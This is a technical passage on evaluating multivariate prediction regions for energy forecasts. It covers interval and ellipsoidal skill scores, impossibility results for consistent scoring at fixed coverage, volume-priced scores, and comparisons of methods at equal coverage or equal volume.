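Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, missing by 1 MW raises the score as much as 20 MW of extra width. Robert Winkler proposed the score in 1972, and forecasting competitions for energy and business data have since used versions of it. Its expected value is lowest when l and h are the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles, because it is a sum of two quantile scores. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that among such sums it is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when all values shift by the same amount.

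If a 24-hour box is scored by adding the interval scores of its 24 hours, the expected total depends only on each hour's own distribution, so the 24 marginal intervals score best. With independent standard normal errors, marginal 90% intervals have an expected score of 4.13 per hour, but together they contain only 8% of days. The box that contains the whole day 90% of the time scores worse, at 5.73 per hour. If each hour is instead scored at level 1−α/24, the Bonferroni box scores best, but its joint coverage can be anywhere from 90% to 99.6%.

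Even for a single quantity, a good interval score does not guarantee exact coverage if some values have positive probability. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The interval from 1 to 2 covers 80% of outcomes and the interval from 0 to 3 covers all of them, but both have an expected score of 3 at the 80% level. The same ambiguity can arise for wind farms that often produce exactly zero power.

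### The ellipsoidal skill score

Golestaneh and colleagues proposed a score that uses joint coverage directly. For T forecasts, it is

| (1/T) Σₜ (hitₜ − (1−α)) × Vₜ^(1/d) |

where hitₜ is 1 if region t contains the whole outcome and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the region's volume. They add the scores for all 19 nominal levels, and lower totals are better.

If the volume is the same for every forecast, the score equals V^(1/d) times the gap between observed and nominal coverage. Any region with exact coverage therefore scores zero, however large it is. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, describes an extreme example, which divides the range of possible outcomes into tiny boxes and keeps a smaller box with 90% of the volume inside each. If the density is smooth, the union of the smaller boxes contains almost exactly 90% of outcomes in every situation. This region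 uses no forecast and fills 90% of the possible range, yet its ellipsoidal skill score is practically zero.

In a finite sample, coverage is never quite exact, so a smaller region has an advantage, but it is too slight to be useful. For 24 independent normal quantities, the calibrated box is 1.28 times as wide per dimension as the calibrated ellipsoid. If their misses were independent, the ellipsoid would get the better score only about 58% of the time.

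Poor regions can also score zero. A single point scores zero because it has no volume, even though it almost never contains the outcome. Errors on different days can also cancel. Suppose V^(1/d) is 1 on half the days and 2 on the others, and the 90% region covers 70% of outcomes on the first kind of day and 100% on the second. Overall coverage is 85%, but the expected score is zero because the coverage errors of −20 and +10 percentage points cancel when weighted by V^(1/d).

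Golestaneh and colleagues did not expose these problems in their tests. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a 24-dimensional normal distribution and compared the true ellipsoids with four faulty versions: one with randomly misplaced centres, one with mostly overstated variances, one with the wrong correlation pattern and one with random thresholds. The true ellipsoids scored best. But each fault also changed how often the ellipsoids contained the outcome, and the team did not reset the thresholds to correct this, so the test shows that the score can detect miscalibration.

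For example, with misplaced centres and the settings of that test, the 90% ellipsoids contain only about 6% of outcomes. Resetting the threshold restores 90% coverage but makes the ellipsoids about 50% longer in every direction, which gives them roughly 20,000 times the volume of the true ones. Their expected score then falls almost to zero, like that of the true ellipsoids.

The comparison on real data has the same limitation. For 24 hours of wind power, ellipsoids with fitted thresholds scored 2.12 and those with chi-squared thresholds scored 4.22. For electricity prices, the scores were 0.07 and 0.79. The ellipsoids in each pair had the same centres and covariance matrices and differed only in their thresholds, so the lower scores are evidence of better calibration, but they don't show whether an ellipsoid is a good shape.

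### Why fixed coverage is hard to score

Other formulas have the same difficulty. A scoring function is strictly consistent for some kind of forecast if the correct report always has a better expected score than any incorrect one. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no such function exists for the shortest interval with a given coverage, if the class of possible distributions is broad enough. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result.

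The central argument uses two distributions. At the 90% level, they are:

- F₀, which spreads 90% of its probability evenly from 0 to 1 and the other 10% evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 1].
- F₁, which spreads 90% evenly from 0 to 2 and the other 10% evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 2].

Suppose the forecaster assigns probability λ to F₁ and 1 − λ to F₀. The interval [0, 1] then has probability 0.9 − 0.45λ. This is below 90% for every positive λ, so the correct interval is [0, 2]. With λ = 1%, for example, [0, 1] covers 89.55% of outcomes, but the correct interval is twice as long.

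An average score cannot follow such a jump. Let D(λ) be the expected score of [0, 1] minus that of [0, 2]. Expectations under a mixture are weighted averages, so

D(λ) = (1 − λ) D(0) + λ D(1)

For a score to be strictly consistent, D(0) must be negative, because [0, 1] is correct under F₀, and D(λ) must be positive for every λ above zero. But D is a straight line, so if it is negative at zero, it is also negative for small enough λ above zero. For example, if D(0) is −1 and D(1) is 9, then D(0.01) is −0.9, and the wrong interval still has the better score.

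The argument requires a class of distributions that includes F₀, F₁ and their mixtures. Brehmer and Gneiting extend it to classes that contain the shifted and rescaled versions of a single density and their finite mixtures. This density must have a stretch of zero probability next to its shortest interval, and intervals with higher coverage must be noticeably longer. They also prove a version for count data. Fissler and colleagues show that allowing infinite scores does not help if the class contains all bounded densities.

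Both papers leave open the case of densities that are positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. The interval score does work when every possible density is symmetric with a single peak, because the shortest interval is then the one between the two quantiles.

Fissler and colleagues give a narrower result for prediction regions. Suppose the outcome can only be 0 or 1. At the 90% level, the smallest region is {0} while the probability of 1 is at most 10%, {0, 1} while it is between 10% and 90%, and {1} once it reaches 90%. The correct report jumps again, so no score with finite expected values can be strictly consistent. Their result assumes that the forecaster reports all the smallest regions if there are several, and that the class of distributions contains every mixture of two single-point distributions.

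This does not settle the question for smooth densities, and the interval argument does not apply either. In the example with λ = 1%, the smallest region can include a separate piece of length 0.135 between 2 and 5 instead of extending to 2, so its total length changes gradually as λ grows.

A short calculation does rule out the scores that a forecaster is most likely to try. Consider any smooth score of the form

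a(V) − b(V) × hit

and let p(V) be the highest probability that a region of volume V can have. The expected score is a(V) − b(V)p(V), and at its minimum

a′(V) − b′(V)p(V) − b(V)p′(V) = 0

For the 90% region to be the best report, this equation must hold where p(V) = 0.9. The slope p′(V) is the density at the region's edge. Two distributions can have 90% regions of the same volume but different densities at the edge, and the equation then holds for both only if b(V) = 0, in which case the score does not depend on the outcome.

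### Setting a price on volume

Scoring becomes possible if the user fixes something other than coverage. One choice is a price κ, the amount of volume that the user would accept in exchange for a hit. The score is then

V − κ × hit

For a forecast with density f, the expected score of a region R is the integral of 1 − κf(y) over R. It is lowest if R contains exactly the outcomes for which this expression is negative, so the best region is

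R = { y : f(y) > 1/κ }

This is a highest density region with the same density cut-off every day, rather than the same coverage. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025) takes a related approach to training. It scores a nested family of regions by an area criterion and shows that the minimiser is the same as when volume and coverage are traded off at a given rate.

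The drawback appears on days when the forecast is uncertain. The table shows the best region for one normally distributed quantity, with κ set to give 90% coverage at a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation | Best region extends | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1.01 | 96% |
| 1 | ±1.64 | 90% |
| 2 | ±2.30 | 75% |
| 3 | ±2.14 | 52% |
| 4 | empty | 0% |

As uncertainty grows, the best region first widens, then shrinks and finally vanishes, because even the most likely outcomes no longer have enough probability density to justify their volume. With 24 independent normal quantities, this happens much faster. An operator needs the region most on uncertain days, but its coverage falls from 90% to 56% when every standard deviation is 20% larger than usual, and the region is empty when every standard deviation is twice as large.

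George Casella, Gene Hwang and Christian Robert described a similar paradox for confidence intervals in 1993. If the loss is an interval's length minus a reward for coverage, the usual interval for a normal mean does worse than one that shrinks to a single point whenever the estimated variance is large.

Replacing V with V^(1/d), which is better for reporting size, does not solve the problem. For the same 24 quantities, the best region is then either empty or has at least 94% coverage, regardless of how size is weighted against coverage, so a 90% region is never the best.

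Could the price change from day to day? Ohn gives a formula that shows what it would have to be. Let R* be the smallest region with probability 1−α and f_α the density at its edge. For any other region R,

V(R) − V(R*) = (P(R) − (1−α)) / f_α + E(R)

The first term is the volume saved by covering too little or added by covering too much. The second, E(R), is never negative and measures the volume wasted on a poor shape. It equals the integral of |f(y) − f_α| / f_α over the outcomes that lie in only one of the two regions. Rearranging the formula shows that when κ = 1/f_α, the expected score of R exceeds that of R* by exactly E(R). The right value of κ therefore depends on the true density at the edge of R*, which changes from day to day and is unknown to the forecaster.

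Ohn's simulations compare two ways of setting density cut-offs when the density is known exactly. They use 1,000 past outcomes to set either one density cut-off for all cases or one probability level, from which each case gets its own cut-off. Each case has three inputs and two or five quantities to predict. The "clusters" distribution mixes four normal distributions with very different spreads, and the "ring" distribution mixes a broad normal distribution with one concentrated near a circle. Volume is measured relative to the smallest regions with 90% coverage in every case. The coverage gap is the average distance between coverage and 90% at 20 chosen input values.

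| Data (quantities) | Volume: one cut-off | Volume: one level | Coverage gap: one cut-off | Coverage gap: one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (2) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 4.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Clusters (5) | 0.64 | 0.99 | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Ring (2) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Ring (5) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 3.4 points | 1.0 point |

Both methods' regions contained close to 90% of outcomes overall. The single cut-off gave a smaller total volume in all four tests, by as much as 36%, but only because it covered uncertain cases too rarely, as in the comparison by Dheur and colleagues. Someone who looked only at average coverage and total volume would miss this flaw and prefer the single cut-off.

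### Comparing regions at equal coverage or equal volume

No single score is sufficient, so a forecaster has to combine several imperfect comparisons. One is to set each method's threshold so that its regions contain the same share of the test outcomes, say 90%, and then compare the regions' volumes. Using the test outcomes to set the thresholds is acceptable here because the purpose is to compare shapes. The forecaster still has to report the coverage of the original regions separately, because this adjustment hides any miscalibration.

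In high dimensions, small errors in coverage have a large effect on volume. For 24 normal quantities, an ellipsoid with 87% coverage has 38% less volume than one with 90%, although it is only 2% narrower in each direction. Conformal thresholds from 99 past days typically produce coverage errors of this size. A volume ratio of 0.62 between two methods could therefore be due entirely to chance, so a block bootstrap should recompute the thresholds in every resample.

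The way of averaging volume across days also matters, because a method can reduce its average volume by covering uncertain days less. Suppose the 24 quantities have a 20% larger spread on some days, and a method is not allowed to issue tiny or empty regions. For a given overall coverage, a method that covers 90% of outcomes on ordinary days covers only 56% on the uncertain days if it minimises the average volume, 87% if it minimises the average of V^(1/d), and 90% if it minimises the average log volume. The average log volume is the fairest summary when days differ mainly in the size of their errors, but it needs a check for very small regions, because a single region of zero volume makes it minus infinity.

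The reverse comparison, which gives the methods' regions equal volume and counts hits, has better theoretical support. Brehmer and Gneiting show that for intervals of a fixed length, a score of −1 for a hit and 0 for a miss is strictly consistent for the interval with the highest coverage, and that it is essentially the only such score. The consistency result carries over to regions, because the most probable region of a given volume has the highest expected number of hits. To compare methods A and B, the forecaster rescales B's region each day to the volume of A's and counts the days on which only one of the two regions contains the outcome.

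In many dimensions this test is very sensitive. If we shrink the calibrated 90% box for 24 independent normal quantities to the volume of the 90% ellipsoid, its coverage drops to 53%. A few weeks of independent forecasts would usually be enough to show that the ellipsoid is sharper. Like the comparison at equal coverage, the test evaluates only shape, so it cannot show whether either method chose the right size. It also requires regions that can be rescaled and whose volumes are known accurately.

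### Filtering, plotting and ordered scores

Many studies instead discard methods whose coverage is too far from nominal and rank the others by volume. Li and colleagues, for example, compared region sizes where coverage was within five percentage points of the target. The results depend on the tolerance, and within it the ranking favours methods that cover too little. For 24 normal quantities, an 85% ellipsoid has only about 15% of the volume of a 95% one, yet both would pass a filter that accepts coverage within five points of 90%. Requiring at least 90% observed coverage avoids this, but it rejects about half of perfectly calibrated methods by chance.

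A plot of coverage error against size shows the trade-off without requiring a tolerance. In Ohn's test, for example, the methods predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington by casual and by registered users, on a log scale, from the hour, temperature and humidity. All the methods had between 89% and 90% coverage overall. The table gives the average gap between coverage and 90% within 15 groups of test hours, and the average area of the regions. Chance alone would give a gap of about 1.4 percentage points.

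| Region at the 90% level | Coverage gap within groups | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density region, neural network | 2.1 points | 4.28 |
| The same, with local calibration | 3.4 points | 5.21 |
| Highest density region, local linear estimate | 3.6 points | 5.37 |
| The same, with local calibration | 2.5 points | 5.63 |
| Local ellipsoid | 1.9 points | 4.70 |
| Balls of equal radius around draws | 3.5 points | 5.51 |
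| Optimal transport | 5.0 points | 5.96 |

Local calibration sets each region's cut-off using outcomes from similar cases. It made the network's regions worse on both measures. For the local linear estimate, it reduced the gap by 1.1 points but increased the area by 5%, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. The network's ordinary regions and the ellipsoid were better on both measures than all the other methods shown. The ellipsoid's gap was smaller than the network's by less than the margin of error, so its 10% larger area is the clearer difference between the two.

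For each method, the forecaster can vary the threshold and plot the region's average size against its observed coverage, which is more informative than plotting a single point. If one method's curve lies below another's throughout, that method gives smaller regions at every coverage level. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the coverage level the user needs. The curves show average coverage, so the forecaster still needs to check coverage within groups separately.

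One can also keep the two criteria as separate numbers and give one priority over the other. Fissler and Hoga (2022), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, do this for forecasts of financial risk. One of their forecasts pairs a high quantile of losses in a reference market with a high quantile of another market's losses on days when the reference market's losses reach that quantile. They show that no single score is strictly consistent for the pair, but that an ordered pair of scores can be. Forecasts are compared on the first score, and on the second only if the first is tied.

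Exact ties almost never occur in data, so their statistical test requires the first scores to be equal on average and compares the forecasts on the second score. They applied it to German and US stock indices and found that a t copula, which allows joint extremes, did better than a Gaussian copula, with p-values close to 3%. They also concluded that one year of daily data is too short for such comparisons.

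Applied to prediction regions, Fissler and Hoga's ordering would put coverage error first and volume second, although their proof concerns other quantities. The forecaster first tests whether the methods' coverage differs from the nominal level or from each other's, and compares volumes only if there is no clear difference. With a short test period, almost all methods would be treated as tied on coverage. In the earlier example of 245 days, a coverage difference of 2.4 points had a standard error of 1.8 points and would count as a tie. The region with less coverage could then be preferred for its smaller volume only because the test was too weak to detect the shortfall in coverage. It helps to decide in advance how large a difference in coverage would matter, and to check that the test period is long enough to detect it.

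### Scoring the scenarios instead

To choose between forecasting models, the forecaster can score the scenarios instead of the regions. Brehmer and Gneiting regard full predictive distributions as the gold standard, partly because well-understood methods exist for evaluating them. Proper scores such as the energy and variogram scores avoid the problem of fixed coverage, but they still respond weakly to errors in dependence. If the model supplies a density, the logarithmic score is often more sensitive.

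A good scenario score does not show that the region built from the scenarios has the right threshold or a suitable shape.
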